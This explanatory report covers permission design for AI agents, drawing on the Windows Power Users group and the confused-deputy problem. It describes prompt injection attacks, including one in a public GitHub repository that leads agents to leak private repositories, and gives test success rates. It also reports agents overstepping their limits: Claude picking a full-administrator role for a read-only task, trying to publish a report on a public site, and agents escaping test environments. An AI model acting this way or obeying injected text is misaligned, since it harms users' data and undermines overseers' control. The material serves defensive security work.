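Other results vary widely. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to choose a skill (a set of written instructions for one kind of work) for each of 600 requests. The models chose one that was too powerful, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. When Xu asked six models to choose among sets of permissions, 99% of their 1,708 choices contained no smaller set that would have been enough for the task. One likely reason for the difference is that Xu's models were choosing permissions directly, while those in the other tests were choosing a way to get something done. Li and colleagues also deliberately made the more powerful options more convenient.

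OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. But a case inside Anthropic shows that the behaviour also occurs in real work. Someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing information on a cloud service. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

Anthropic describes only one such case and doesn't say how often similar cases occur. This one involved no attacker and apparently no wish for power, only a much broader role than the task required. If Claude's credentials allowed it to assign that role, the tier was already unbounded, and only the automated reviewer's judgement prevented the assignment.

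### The confused deputy

An agent that never overreaches on its own may still overreach for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened to an ordinary program at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. When a customer named the billing file for the output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

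The code that saved the output was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler extra rights. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which to use for each file. Programming it to reject the billing file would not have protected other sensitive files in the folder.

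Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are different from the Linux permissions of the same name. Each capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not pass one they did not have.

An agent is in a similar position to the compiler, but has an additional weakness. The user's request and the web pages the agent reads all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this, so an attacker can misuse the agent's permissions even if both the user and the agent's developer are honest. Malware could also misuse an honest Power User's rights, but it first had to run on the computer, whereas an attacker may only need the agent to read an email.

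Some of the software for building agents leaves this decision to the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether the details of each call were authorised. An agent with a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's payments could therefore enter an attacker's account. LangChain made this change in a demonstration with a simulated merchant. The change was blocked when a separate program checked the account against a fixed list that neither the model nor the text it read could alter.

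Models are not yet reliable at making such checks themselves. *SudoBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without any information about authorisation, the two requests look identical, and models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs. When given information about the permissions that applied, models handled both requests correctly in 51.8% of confused-deputy pairs, up from 4.9%. In many of the remaining failures, they refused the authorised request.

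### The prompt injection test of July 2026

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude Code and Codex in the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts for each combination of model and setting. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic reported these results:

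| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude without permission checks resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer, though the reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds.

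Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, although Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from it. The testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. They also used their own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer, which could change OpenAI's figures.

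Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. A common rule of thumb is that an event that never happens in *n* independent attempts probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, or about 0.4% for 720 attempts. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who keeps adapting to the newer models.

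In another test that Anthropic describes, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions to see whether auto mode's reviewer would notice them. The reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and the test excluded the model's own resistance to attacks, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

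These results make a given attack much less likely to succeed, at least against some models, but they do not reduce what an agent could do after one succeeds.

### Harm without escalation

Power Users membership was dangerous mainly because members could use it to gain administrator rights. An attacker who controls an agent may not need those rights, because the agent may already have access to the user's documents, messages and code, which are often the most valuable things on a computer.

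*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. An agent asked to summarise the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. But if the user has connected the agent with a classic token, an older type of credential, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

Security researchers reported in 2025 that an attacker could exploit this excess by putting a malicious instruction in a public repository. The instruction could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent could do this without breaking into another account, because it already had access to private data, read text written by a stranger, and had a way to send information out. Each of these conditions is common in ordinary work, and the danger comes from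 combining them, as with the two harmless-looking permissions that led from Clerk to System.

An agent can cause such harm without an attacker. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that stricter permissions have a limit. The system it describes checks each action's purpose, the kind of data involved and where the data is going. Suppose an agent may describe an unpublished security flaw in a comment that outsiders can read. A one-line description and a complete account of the flaw have the same purpose, kind of data and destination, so a system that ignores the content and the amount must allow both or refuse both.

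The same system worked well against attacks that needed a forbidden destination or extra rights. One model attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 test cases and another in 44, and the system blocked every attempt. In a separate test with longer conversations, it reduced the share of runs with leaks from 84.4% to 20%. A tier can therefore limit what an agent may do and still allow some of the worst harms to its user.

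### Authority spread across services

Russinovich could find what Power Users could change by examining the files, registry and services of one Windows computer. An agent may also have credentials for email, cloud storage, a code-hosting site and a customer database, each with its own permissions, so no single access control list shows everything the agent can do. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that anyone who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. Some tools may be more dangerous together than a list of them suggests. For example, an agent that can read a user's email may also receive the password-reset links that other services send.

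Even within one company's services, it can be hard to tell which of two sets of permissions is smaller. Xu gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of these permissions is enough:

| Permission | Operations it allows | Services it reaches | Can it change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

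A read-only permission protects better against deleted data, but one that reaches fewer services may protect better against leaks. Xu found no single smallest choice for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% on Google's services. Xu generated these tasks from the companies' published tables, so the figures do not measure how often real agents face such a choice.

A simple ranking like that of the Windows groups can mislead when permissions differ in several ways. Microsoft rates Graph permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives a 4 to both of the permissions that allow creating permission grants, although one covers about thirty times as many operations as the other.

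Still, the tables Xu used are public, and a program can use them to calculate exactly which operations each permission allows. An administrator can therefore work out an agent's nominal rights on these services, but not its effective authority.

### Less old software to accommodate

Microsoft gave Power Users such broad permissions because older programs would not run without them. Most tools for agents are only a few years old, so their makers can design them for narrow permissions from the start. GitHub already offers a fine-grained token that can limit an agent to reading a single repository. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa write that this limit would have prevented the leak of private repositories.

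Newer software can still request more access than it needs. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to people's Google accounts and judged that 50 of them (81%) did so. The researchers could not see the apps' code, so they inferred each app's needs from its description. These were ordinary apps rather than agents, but many agents will use the same permission systems, which Google and other companies designed for people and conventional programs.

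Agents also have reason to ask for broad rights because their users want them to do many different things. After summarising the issues in one repository, an agent might have to repair its code and then work on a different repository. Microsoft could expect the need for Power Users to shrink as developers corrected their programs, but the range of tasks people give agents is unlikely to narrow, so a tier that covers all of them will probably stay broad.

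### Rights for a single task

One way to avoid such a broad tier is to give an agent new rights for each task. Unlike elevation under User Account Control, this can limit what the rights cover as well as how long they last.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared setting permissions by task with fixed limits for each department of an invented company. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. With riskier permissions given more weight, department limits removed 27.9% of the total, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

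That total includes some permissions that the agents needed. The model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, more than twice the 10% limit that Noyan had set in advance for practical use. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which larger, leading models also withheld needed access and granted unnecessary access.

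Precise instructions make an agent's permissions easier to set. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that converts the user's request into rules for individual actions, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain person. With precisely worded tasks, the system allowed all 100 intended runs and blocked all 634 hostile actions. With less precise wording, 29 tasks lacked details the system needed, so it asked the user. Frequent questions could bring back the approval fatigue that such systems are meant to avoid.

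An attacker may also influence the description of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader rights than the user intended. The protection should therefore be strongest when the system sets the rights from the user's own words, before the agent reads any outside content.

Rights also need to end promptly. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title as the term for temporary access that outlasts the step that justified it. In its example, an agent needs a second file to complete a change, and the system withdraws access to that file as soon as the step is finished. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories. If one agent has passed work to others, Tran-Truong and colleagues' system can cancel all their rights together, so none of them continues after the user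 stops the task.

Expiry helps less once the agent has used its access. An agent can publish a password within an hour, and a harmful file it adds to a project stays there after its edit access expires. The model may also still have private information in its context, the text it is working from.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a way to deal with that last problem. Their system would record whether an agent had encountered private data, untrusted text or an outside channel during a session, and would keep the record even after the corresponding rights expired. Extra rights would draw on a limited budget, and their price would rise as the agent came closer to having all three:

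price multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the three already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system would refuse any request that added the third, whatever the budget. This is only a proposal, and it would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project.

Products do not yet consistently limit agents to narrow, temporary permissions. Under Microsoft's principles, agents on Windows should have rights that are "granular, specific and time bound", but in the December 2025 preview, a user could give an agent permanent access to six personal folders with one choice.

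### Disposable environments

A Power User worked on a computer that might stay in use for years, so an altered service could remain there until an administrator logged on or somebody restarted the machine. An agent can work in an environment that its user deletes afterwards. For example, a company using Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents can discard an agent's cloud computer if an attacker takes it over.

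Deleting the agent's environment also deletes any programs the agent altered there, so nobody with more rights can later run them. But users normally want to keep the agent's work, and whatever they copy out can still cause harm when they run it. The agent can also use any credentials in the environment to act on outside systems, and deleting the environment does not undo a payment or recover a stolen file.

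The environment must also contain the agent until the user deletes it, and companies have disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments. A disposable computer is most useful when it has only what the task needs and someone checks the results before using them elsewhere.

### Logging and undoing actions

Malware that used a Power User's rights ran under the same account as the user, whereas an agent can have its own account. Under Microsoft's principles, Windows should also be able to verify agents' actions with a log that reveals tampering. Such a log can help a company find an altered file before anyone runs it, but only if someone checks the log in time.

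Anthropic's large sample of tool calls also suggests that people can undo nearly all of an agent's actions. This is good evidence that people will often be able to repair ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they could repair the damage from an attack, because an attacker can choose irreversible actions.
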